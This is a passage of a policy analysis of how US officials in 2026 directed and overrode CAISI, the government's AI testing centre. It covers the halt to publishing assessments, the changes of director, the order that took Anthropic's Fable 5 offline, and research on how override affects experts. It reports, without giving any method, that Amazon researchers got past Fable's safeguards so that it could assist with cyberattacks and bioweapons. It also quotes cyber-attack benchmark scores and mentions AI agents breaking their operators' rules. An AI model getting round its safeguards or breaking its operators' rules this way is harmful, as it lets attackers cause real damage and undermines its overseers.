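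The change of president can't explain everything, because publishing such studies had already become "very difficult" under Biden, according to a former NIST employee. The former employee compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. Withholding a list of working attacks can be reasonable, at least until companies have fixed the faults, but that reason doesn't appear in any of the accounts in The Decoder.

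When managers withhold a report because they expect political leaders to object, the decision is harder to correct than an order, because nobody has to sign anything and a manager can always say that the report needs more work. The manager may also misjudge what the leaders want. In July 2025 the new administration's Action Plan called for much the same kind of testing as in the unpublished study, so an official who had asked might have got permission to publish at least part of it. The new leadership could also have released the report but has not.

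### The instruction to stop publishing assessments

The clearest direct order came on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They were also to set how capable a model must be to be covered by the process. The order let the director of the NSA, which handles electronic intelligence, decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

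A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. As far as outsiders know, nobody asked its staff to change a result.

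White House officials had also told CAISI in May to take down an announcement that it would test models from Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the text from its website without explanation. Testing continued, according to Transformer's two sources, but the deletion left the public without an official statement of which companies had agreed to be tested.

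The administration has given no detailed public reason for the halt. When the *Journal* asked, a White House spokeswoman replied that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans while promoting innovation. There is a security case for the halt, though. AI models had recently become good enough at breaking into computers to worry the government, and Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in testing. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability might help a criminal choose which product to try, or show a hostile government how American testers work. And while officials are still deciding which models to treat as dangerous, a separate public verdict from CAISI could contradict theirs.

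These are good reasons to keep some things secret, but weaker ones for withholding every assessment, because testers can publish a score without revealing the questions. NIST itself began a programme in July that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Some administration officials also objected because they thought the executive order had given CAISI's existing work to a new group, and they saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to take control of testing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers and called for it to have more money and responsibility. The company had an interest in the outcome because it already had a working relationship with CAISI and might find the security agencies slower or stricter. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, worried that overzealous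 testing by any agency would delay products.

The reporting establishes fairly well that officials gave the instruction, but it is much less reliable on their motives. They may have acted because of a bureaucratic contest, a real security concern, or both, and unnamed sources involved in such a contest are rarely neutral about it.

The first known question from Congress came on 26 June, when Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In the letter, released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), he agreed that the NSA had expertise the country needed and suggested that the two bodies work together. He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and alerts American companies to unsafe Chinese models. By August more members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped,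 according to ABC News. No public reply has resolved the question.

The White House has also withheld a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. Companies can follow a framework that the government gives them privately, but outsiders can't tell how demanding it is or whether a company that claims to have followed it did so.

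### What CAISI published afterwards

CAISI published some work after news of the halt, so ABC News's November 2026 report that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad if taken literally. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared on 23 July, some six weeks after that news. In the autumn CAISI also issued ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA, for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing.

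The halt most likely covers separate assessments of American models and leaves room for assessments of Chinese models and for general guidance, though no official has said so publicly. This would fit the Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Cairncross's instruction, as reported, did not obviously cancel that directive. UK AISI's involvement may also have helped get the work published, because an American official can't forbid a British agency to publish.

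The Kimi assessment complicates the security argument, because it also contained results for American models. On a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, the leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 32.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. It is hard to see why a figure like 20 out of 41 would be safe to print in a report about a Chinese model but too dangerous in one about an American model, though more detailed findings might still be too dangerous to publish.

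Publishing test results also lets outsiders see how certain a result is. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A summary saying only that the model "can attack a network" would omit this uncertainty.

A rule that allows reports on one country's products but blocks them on another's will distort what the public learns, even if every report is accurate. In September 2025, CAISI's study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the company's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. The study used 19 sets of tests and named the American models it compared. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Lutnick as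 saying that "American AI dominates". The numbers may well be right, but the American models also complied with some malicious requests, and nobody expects a press release about that under the present arrangement.

### Europe's postponement

The European Union loosened its AI rules the same summer by passing a law. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make or use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to meet new duties from August 2026. Technical committees were late with the detailed standards for how to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then negotiated the text. The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

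| | Halt at CAISI | European Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| When the public could learn of it | After officials had given the instruction, from unnamed sources | About eight months before it took effect |
| Who had to agree | Officials in one administration | The European Parliament and the member states' governments |
| Reasons | No detailed public explanation | Published with the proposal |
| What changed | What the public may read | When companies must comply |
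| When it ends | Once the executive order is in effect, with no public date | December 2027 for most high-risk systems, August 2028 for those built into regulated products |

The European change probably reduced protection more in the short run, since it suspended legal duties, while the American one hid reports that no company had to follow. Industry lobbied for the delay, and many European campaigners thought it was a mistake. Passing the delay into law did not make it wise, and lawmakers were under pressure, with only six days to spare.

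Because the change went through the legislature, opponents could read the proposal, dispute the claim that the standards were late, and ask their representatives to vote against it. Lawmakers also changed the proposal, for instance by adding a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Anyone who dislikes the result can look up who supported it. An instruction to staff allows none of this unless somebody leaks it, and whoever issued it can widen, narrow or drop it without telling anyone.

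Governments can't pass a law every time they want to keep a test result secret, and some security decisions have to be quick, but they can still announce that they have made a decision. The June executive order was public, so anyone could read that the new testing process would be classified and who would run it. Cairncross could also have published the instruction to CAISI, with a reason and a review date, while keeping every assessment secret.

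## How political officials direct public testers and decide on single models

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. They had started changing who ran the centre two months earlier. Officials who choose a testing centre's director and decide whom its staff report to can influence the work before there are results to publish. Officials can also bypass the testers and decide whether a particular model stays on sale. The Trump administration did both in 2026.

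### CAISI's changing directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI before joining Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024. He was gone within days, and there are two accounts of why.

MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. According to Transformer, he was removed four days into the job. Anthropic was fighting the administration in court at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

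The Commerce Department gave a different account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns had not finished onboarding when the department selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

Why Burns left matters more than whether he had formally started. The department didn't say in its statement what was wrong with its first choice, so the *Post*'s explanation is the only one available, and it is plausible. MeriTalk found the Anthropic job on Burns's LinkedIn profile, so the people at Commerce who picked him almost certainly knew about it, and it was probably the White House that was surprised.

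The reported objection to Burns as director was only about Anthropic, which he had just left, although he had also worked at OpenAI. The objection is reasonable, because he would have to judge his former employer's models and those of its rivals, and a mistake in either direction would look like bias. But the same concern applies to OpenAI, and the usual remedy is for an official to stay out of decisions about the former employer.

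Removing a director gives the next one an idea of what could get them fired, but it isn't in itself an override, because nobody has set aside a finding.

The CAISI job went to Chris Fall, who had spent much of his career managing government research. He had been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research and, in Trump's first term, director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. He then spent about three years as a vice-president of MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical work for the government, and was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he got the job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall was a far more experienced administrator than Burns, but nothing in his published career history suggests that he knew the companies' models from the inside, as Burns did.

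Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement had called him "the next Director" and, as Mitchell quotes it, mentioned no time limit. In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked Lutnick to justify what he described as the White House's abrupt ousting of both directors. Khanna (2026) had good grounds for saying this about Burns, but the evidence is thin for Fall, because the administration gave no reason for his departure and no published account describes anyone pushing him out.

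Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head of CAISI. He is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and had been running NIST for less than three weeks. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still didn't have one in early November.

### Whom the staff answer to

The technology news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA carried a Reuters summary of the story on 12 October. Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and later a manager at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Cairncross, one of the officials behind the halt to CAISI's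 publications, is a lawyer and former Republican Party official, and neither man came to his post from testing AI models.

A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would be about when Burns left. So the White House was not simply taking the centre from a reluctant department. A White House official blamed the planned move on trouble coordinating with Commerce, and argued that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

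A looser arrangement emerged four weeks later. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, described the request for informal reporting to a White House office as recent. This may be a weaker form of the October plan or a first step towards it. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

An informal arrangement leaves the official chain from CAISI through NIST to the Commerce Secretary unchanged but adds a second one that no public document describes. Outsiders can't tell whether White House officials are allowed only to see results early or also to ask for changes, and the staff may not know either. If the officials involved are still Kratsios and Cairncross, Congress has at least some leverage over them, because their posts require Senate confirmation and committees can ask them to testify.

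The case for moving CAISI closer to the president starts with its small budget and staff. It gets $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan from a federal modernisation fund, spread over two years. Transformer therefore counts about $15 million for 2026 and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times that. The Associated Press's ratio of one to eight is consistent with this if applied to the yearly $10 million alone, since both calculations give UK AISI roughly $80–90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

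A centre that small will struggle to get a Cabinet secretary to read its reports when it sits within a standards agency, in a department that mainly promotes trade. Officials who work alongside the president's advisers would have a better chance, and could also ask for money.

Britain's experience gives this argument some support. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer judges that it has more influence across government than CAISI does. Closeness to a head of government evidently needn't ruin a testing body. But UK AISI's findings also appear in developers' published reports on their own models, so a minister would have trouble hiding an attempt to soften one. A softened finding would be much harder to notice at CAISI, which had largely stopped publishing assessments of American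 models by the time the White House drew its staff closer.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration was turning model safety into a national security matter that needed executive discretion and secrecy. He cited as evidence the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority. CAISI's staff therefore work under or alongside an acting director, a Commerce Secretary, White House officials and Clayton's force, and no law specifies which of them the staff must tell about a worrying result.

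### The executive order that Trump dropped in May

Technical staff often play no part in the administration's disputes over AI. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. A White House team had spent months negotiating the order and had consulted a range of industry executives, but Trump scrapped it. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told others that David Sacks had talked Trump out of it in a last-minute call.

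Sacks no longer ran AI policy. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he had left his post as AI "czar" in March, at the end of the 130 days his type of appointment allowed, and had become co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. But the president still listened to him, and that was enough for him to influence AI policy.

Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were caught off guard and unhappy. Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system. Sacks is a venture capitalist, Bessent used to manage a hedge fund and Wiles is a political strategist, so this was a disagreement among political advisers rather than a politician overruling experts. They disagreed about how long to delay an industry for the sake of security, and the one who spoke to the president last won. No published account describes Trump rejecting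 a recommendation from CAISI or NIST.

In the order he did sign, on 2 June, he asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for review, according to Quartz (2026). Ten days later, while officials were still working out how to apply the order, the administration acted against Anthropic.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

The government had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier. The White House said a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *They screwed us*, that the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing to be threatened.

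Then researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's two newest models. Officials feared that users could get help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats the safeguards were meant to block. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June, according to Axios. Sy and Hudgins, of the American broadcaster PBS, date the warning to Friday. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so the call was probably not an attempt to damage a competitor.

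Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened next. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that the company dismissed the finding as "not a real issue" and refused to do anything. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. Administration officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the new executive order, but the company says it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable. Axios does not identify who gave that approval. If Anthropic is right, one part of the government reversed another part's approval within days.

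Sy and Hudgins report that Trump agreed with the concern and that Lutnick signed the letter. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. In a statement reposted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern (Willison, 2026).

Lutnick had used export controls, which limit what technology can go to foreigners. In his letter, he told Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. He did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting everyone off, and it disabled Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5 for all customers that night.

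CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The findings of those evaluations are not public.

| Person | Background | Reported part in the affair |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon | Technology executive | Took his researchers' finding to the administration |
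| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | Hedge fund manager | Heard Jassy's warning; later pressed Commerce to help restore access |
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | Head of a financial services firm | Signed the letter; later lifted the controls |
| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Political strategist | Joined Bessent in pressing for access to resume |
| Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council | Policy aide who had worked with Sacks | Pushed for demands that were easier on industry |
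| Chris Fall, director of CAISI | Manager of government research | Received a briefing; held technical meetings with Anthropic afterwards |

It isn't clear how much of this was Lutnick's own decision. Axios, in *Inside the White House's AI power center*, presents the affair as his return to favour. According to Transformer, he mattered less than Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Neither account lists Fall among the decision-makers.

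Bessent was an odd person to warn, since he doesn't oversee AI testing. But companies trusted him, and Jassy presumably called the official he thought would act. A CAISI researcher might have asked Amazon for the method and tried it on other models before telling anyone that Fable was unusually dangerous.

### Whether the evidence justified the order

Many cybersecurity experts who read the Amazon report said that other models could do some of the same things and that the government had overreacted, according to Amrith Ramkumar, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter whom Sy interviewed. Anthropic made the same argument and included some open-source models in the comparison. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter complaining that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, the people who use AI to find and fix security holes.

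Some of these critics had an interest in the outcome or already disliked the administration, and the Amazon report has never been public. But their argument doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. The order should be judged by how much danger it removed, which is less than the danger Fable posed if attackers could switch to another model. Suppose, to invent some figures, that ten attackers would each have used the flaw in one successful attack over three weeks, and that eight of them could have done as well with another model. The order then prevents two attacks. If defenders would have used Fable and Mythos to stop three others in the same period, the order has made things slightly worse. If only four attackers could switch, it prevents six attacks and looks sensible. CAISI could have helped estimate how many could switch, because it tests many companies' models.

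There is still a case for acting first. A large company with no obvious motive to exaggerate had given officials a credible warning about a model that anyone could use. Officials could restore access if the warning proved overblown, but they could not undo a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. Someone applying an upper-bound rule, which treats a danger as real until evidence excludes it, would probably have wanted some restriction that weekend.

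The restriction they chose fits the evidence badly, though, because a way around a model's safeguards works equally well for Americans and foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, it could have complied fully with the order and still left the flaw open to American citizens in the United States. The order dealt with the flaw only because compliance happened to require a complete shutdown.

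Officials may have been worried about more than the flaw. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* relays a report that emphasizes suspected Chinese access, and a ban on foreign users makes much more sense as a response to that suspicion. Alternatively, the Commerce Department may have used export controls because they were the strongest power it had ready. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called their use an escalation. According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, but it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases and asked for a process set out in law.

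The order was an override towards restriction. Anthropic's staff had assessed the models and the company had released them, but officials replaced that judgement with their own. The Amazon report complicates the label, because it was new technical evidence and an override by definition involves none. But the report was about a weakness in the safeguards, and officials mainly needed to know whether that weakness made Fable more dangerous than the models they did not restrict. No one has described any new evidence they had on that question, and several of the experts who had read the report disagreed with them. Without knowing what CAISI concluded, it is impossible to say whether officials overrode it too.

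Access stayed off for nearly three weeks. Lutnick then lifted the controls and said that Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. That would be a technical reason for restoring access if somebody had tested the repaired safeguards against a standard set in advance, but the published accounts mostly describe who was involved rather than any tests. Fall held technical meetings. Three of Anthropic's senior technical staff were also due to meet the Commerce Department on the Monday after the order, which suggests that engineers discussed the flaw in detail. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

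Before the talks began, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that one solution was to make sure nobody could get past the safeguards, though perfect resistance might be impossible. Failing that, the source said, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Engineers could not test a model against that second standard. If the standard had been perfect resistance, no developer could have kept a model on sale.

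### GPT-5.6 and the request about UK AISI

OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group, at the government's request. The administration later approved a wider release. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to this decision as well.

A request is less coercive than an export control, and OpenAI could in principle have refused. But Axios thought that Lutnick had in effect created a licensing regime that might extend to other developers, and refusing a request is risky for a company in that position. Requests also leave less to challenge. Anthropic could publish and dispute the terms of its order, and lawyers could analyse the legal basis. When a company agrees to hold a model back, the decision is legally its own, and neither side has to produce the evidence.

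A limited release still suited the problem better than the Fable order. It let some customers use the model while officials examined it, and it came before the public depended on the product. If the government had made each wider stage of the release depend on a result from CAISI, the process would have been close to an ordinary safety review.

A request to hold new models back from UK AISI came in September 2026. One argument for it is that an unreleased model that is very good at breaking into computers is sensitive to share with another country, even a close ally, and a government might want its own agencies to look first. But UK AISI has been a more productive tester than CAISI, at least in public. According to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published on GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found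 some that the companies didn't publish. Even so, delaying UK AISI's tests means that developers hear about some faults later, perhaps after release, unless CAISI gets the staff and money to find them itself.

The request also affects CAISI's position. While British evaluators have access to the same models, an American official who wants to play down a result also has to deal with findings from a body he doesn't control. Without those findings, he would only have to persuade CAISI.

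### What nobody was obliged to do

Officials could decide without CAISI's findings on Fable, and did not have to discredit them or order anyone to change them. No statute gives CAISI a role in decisions like these, though some members of Congress want to change that. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

Officials did not have to consult the government's testers. Politico's list of those who weighed in when the White House first responded, which Transformer repeats, includes Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the head of export controls at Commerce and three White House aides, but not Fall, who ran the government's main office for testing such models. The pattern continued in July, when the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The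 Commerce Department was a named participant, but NDTV noted that CAISI was not.

No one had to wait, either. According to Axios' dates, about a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. That is too little time to compare several models carefully, but enough for a tester who already knew Fable to tell a Cabinet secretary whether the finding was surprising.

If CAISI's tests had suggested that Fable was no worse than its rivals, Lutnick could have signed the same letter without explaining why he disagreed. OpenAI's chief executive has similar freedom, but under the Preparedness Framework he at least receives his safety advisers' recommendation. CAISI had no equivalent right to present its view to Lutnick or the president.

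The administration may be moving in this direction. Transformer reports that CAISI is to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House has been preparing, and the October report on the three officials also describes a role for the centre in testing models before release. A role in testing would not by itself give CAISI a part in deciding, which it lacked in June.

A duty to consult CAISI could still let officials act quickly in an emergency. They could restrict a model at once, as long as they got CAISI's written view within a few days and replied to it. Consultation would have taken even less time for Fable, because CAISI had apparently just tested the model and Lutnick could have asked for the results before he signed.

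## What override does to technical staff and to the quality of standards

CAISI had apparently just tested Fable 5 when officials ordered Anthropic to restrict it in June 2026, and the results seem to have had little influence on the order. The order may have affected later work, because people who take difficult technical jobs partly to influence decisions have less reason to do good work if leaders decide without consulting them.

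Political override plausibly affects technical staff and the quality of standards, but the effect is hard to demonstrate. The best studies are of the American civil service, and most of them measure political control in general rather than the overruling of particular findings.

### Why anyone bothers to become an expert

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, built a mathematical model of why officials acquire expertise. In the model, a legislature employs one official for up to two periods. The result of each policy depends on the official's choice and a random factor, which the official can learn in advance by investing in expertise. The legislature decides how far the official may depart from its default policy, which they call discretion.

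Officials come in two types, and the legislature can't tell which it has hired. "Slackers" care only about pay. "Zealots" care about the policy, and want something a little different from what the legislature wants. Outside jobs pay better in the second period, so slackers never learn anything and always leave. A zealot will pay to become an expert, and try to stay, if

(1 − *ρζ*) × [*V*₁(*D*₁) − *V*₀(*D*₁)] + *ρ* × [*V*₁(*D*₂) − *V*₀(*D*₁) − (*w* − *r*)] > *c*.

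Here *V*₁(*D*) is how much an informed zealot with discretion *D* values the expected policy, and *V*₀(*D*) is the same for an uninformed zealot. A newcomer has discretion *D*₁ and a proven expert has *D*₂. The chance that an official who wants to stay can do so is *ρ*, the share of recruits who are zealots is *ζ*, the pay given up by staying is *w* − *r*, and the cost of learning is *c*. The first half of the left side is the benefit of being informed, reduced because an official who stays takes the place of a successor who might also have become an expert. The second half is the benefit of staying with more discretion, minus the lost pay.

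The model has two stable outcomes. In one, the legislature grants no discretion, nobody gains expertise and everyone leaves. In the other, zealots become experts and stay in return for being able to shift policy towards their own preferences. Gailmard and Patty found no stable outcome in which neutral experts faithfully carry out the legislature's wishes. They also found that the legislature may do better without experts when there is little uncertainty, or when the experts' preferences are very far from its own.

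A leader who routinely overrules staff lowers *D*₂, the influence an expert can expect to have in the future. Leaders are most tempted to overrule staff who have already acquired their expertise, because they can then use the staff's knowledge and disregard their advice. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) describe the underlying problem as political leaders' inability to commit themselves not to meddle.

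In Gailmard and Patty's model, the legislature never rejects a finding, so applying their argument to overrides takes an extra step. As an invented example, suppose a sound evaluation of an AI model is worth 100 to the evaluator if leaders heed it and nothing if they don't, and requires effort she values at 30. Her expected net gain is 50 − 30 = 20 if leaders heed half of such evaluations, but 20 − 30 = −10 if they heed a fifth. The work is worthwhile to her only if they heed more than 30%.

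She could also run a quick evaluation that costs 5 and is worth 40 if leaders heed it, or do the full work and soften the conclusion. Softening makes the work worth only 60 but raises the chance that leaders will accept it to 80%, regardless of how they treat blunter reports.

| What the evaluator does | Net value if leaders heed half of evaluations | Net value if leaders heed a fifth |
|---|---|---|
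| Full evaluation, plainly reported | 20 | −10 |
| Quick evaluation | 15 | 3 |
| Full evaluation, softened conclusion | 18 | 18 |

An honest, full evaluation is an evaluator's best choice when leaders often listen, but her worst when they seldom do. She then does best to soften it, and the leaders receive a report that looks as thorough as before. They may conclude that their staff have become more reasonable.

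AI evaluators differ from the officials in the model because they can take most of their skills elsewhere. Gailmard and Patty assume that at least part of an official's expertise loses its value when he leaves. An evaluator who knows statistics or virology keeps that knowledge in any job, but she can't take her access to a company's unreleased models, or much of what she knows about its internal tools. If leaders keep overruling good AI evaluators, the evaluators are therefore probably more likely to leave than to stop learning. In the model, committed experts also have a reason to leave, because when many recruits care about the policy, each expert can assume that somebody else will do the work. AI safety teams may be especially likely to lose people this way, since they mostly recruit people who care about safety.

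### Who leaves, and what they say about it

The most direct research on political control and expertise is by the political scientist Mark Richardson. *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences* (Richardson, 2017) defined politicisation as concentrating influence over policy among political appointees, and found that it increased turnover and reduced investment in expertise. In a 2019 article in *The Journal of Politics*, Richardson used an original survey of US federal executives and found that those who thought their agency was politicised were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build expertise. Potter's *Schedule F*, a review of research on the civil service, gives attending training seminars and consulting outside experts as examples of such activities.

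The data probably come from a 2014 survey that Richardson helped run. Vanderbilt University (2015) reported that he and David Lewis sent 14,698 questionnaires, and the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *Survey on the Future of Government Service* (2015) counted 3,551 responses, or about 24%. The sample of senior people is large, but each person described both the agency and their own plans. Richardson found that executives whose policy preferences differed from the appointees' were more likely to see politicisation. Someone who dislikes the new leadership may therefore both call the agency politicised and want to leave it, even if nobody has overruled anyone.

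Actual departures suggest a real but modest effect. Research on career officials' exits, reported by Federal News Network in late 2016, found that about 8% of senior executives left in a normal year. In the first year of a new administration, the rate rose by 1.6 percentage points, roughly 100 extra people, and by another 0.6 points when the new president's politics clashed with the agency's. These figures describe ordinary changes of government, and senior officials close to a pension have strong reasons to stay. CAISI's staff are a much smaller group, and AI companies want to hire people like them.

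*Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* (2025) examines a more severe conflict, using a survey, interviews and a focus group of Israeli civil servants conducted while the government was trying to limit the Supreme Court's powers and replace legal advisers with political appointees. Those who saw the plan as a threat to democracy were more inclined to leave, and less likely to speak up or exert effort. The case is closer to an override than a normal election is, because the plan threatened to reduce the civil servants' own influence, but the study measures reactions to a change they feared rather than one that had already happened.

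Several well-known people have left AI developers and CAISI. Their stated reasons don't always show disapproval of the leadership, although commentators often interpret the departures that way.

| Who left | When | Public explanation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher at OpenAI | April 2024 | He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly | Whether one decision prompted it |
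| Jan Leike, joint head of OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI | May 2024 | He had long disagreed with leaders about priorities, and his team struggled to get computing power | Whether leaders had rejected a particular finding |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist | May 2024 | He had a personally meaningful project, and was confident OpenAI would build safe AI | Whether his vote to dismiss Altman six months earlier had made staying impossible |
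| Miles Brundage, OpenAI's adviser on readiness for advanced AI | October 2024 | He wanted more independence and freedom to publish | How far limits on publishing reflected disputes about safety |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of a safeguards research team at Anthropic | February 2026 | He wrote in general terms about how hard it is to let values govern actions | Whether he objected to the RSP rewrite published two weeks later |
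| Chris Fall, director of CAISI | July 2026 | The Commerce Department said the job was always temporary | Whether the White House wanted him out |

Leike's explanation is the strongest evidence here. He wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he went on to do similar work at Anthropic, as one would expect of a committed expert with portable skills. But his complaint was about priorities and resources, and none of the six publicly described an executive overruling his recommendation. The timing of a resignation is weak evidence, as Sharma's departure shows. He left close to the rewrite of the RSP, but he didn't name a decision he objected to.

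People also leave AI companies often. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment, estimated in 2025 that about a third of OpenAI's recruits had left within two years, compared with about a fifth of Anthropic's. A list of safety researchers who resigned therefore shows little without figures for how many stayed and how their turnover compared with that of colleagues who build products. Former employees who said nothing weren't necessarily content, because until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements put them at risk of losing their shares if they criticised the company.

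### Staying quiet and softening the message

Staff who stay may stop raising objections. Potter describes a study of Brazil under President Jair Bolsonaro, who replaced many career officials with political appointees. Civil servants said in interviews and surveys that having less qualified political bosses led them to keep quiet, some from fear and others because they thought speaking was pointless. These two reasons call for different remedies, since a company's promise not to punish dissent won't help staff who expect leaders to ignore them.

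In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sent a survey to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 US federal agencies. About half of those who answered agreed that political considerations hindered their agency's ability to make science-based decisions. Hundreds said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, without being ordered to. Only about 7% of the scientists replied, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to reply, so the survey can't establish how common interference was, but the answers about climate change do show that some scientists censored themselves.

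Moynihan, a public administration scholar and open critic of the Trump administration, argues in *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity* that politicisation makes officials less willing to share accurate but unwelcome information. His example is from early 2025, when government sources did not contradict on the record what he calls Elon Musk's lies about federal programmes. The effect is plausible, but the example is weak because most civil servants are not allowed to speak to reporters on the record under any president.

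Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of technical staff at the large AI developers in 2025 or 2026. The companies could easily run one, and it would be more informative than further resignation letters, particularly if it included a question about whether staff had ever changed a finding because they expected a leader to reject it.

A few signs of such anticipation have appeared in AI. NIST managers, for example, reportedly held back the red-teaming study without being asked. Strict rules can have a similar effect, as Holden Karnofsky found under Anthropic's old pause commitment. A rule that attaches severe consequences to one answer can discourage staff from giving it, even when every leader respects their judgement.

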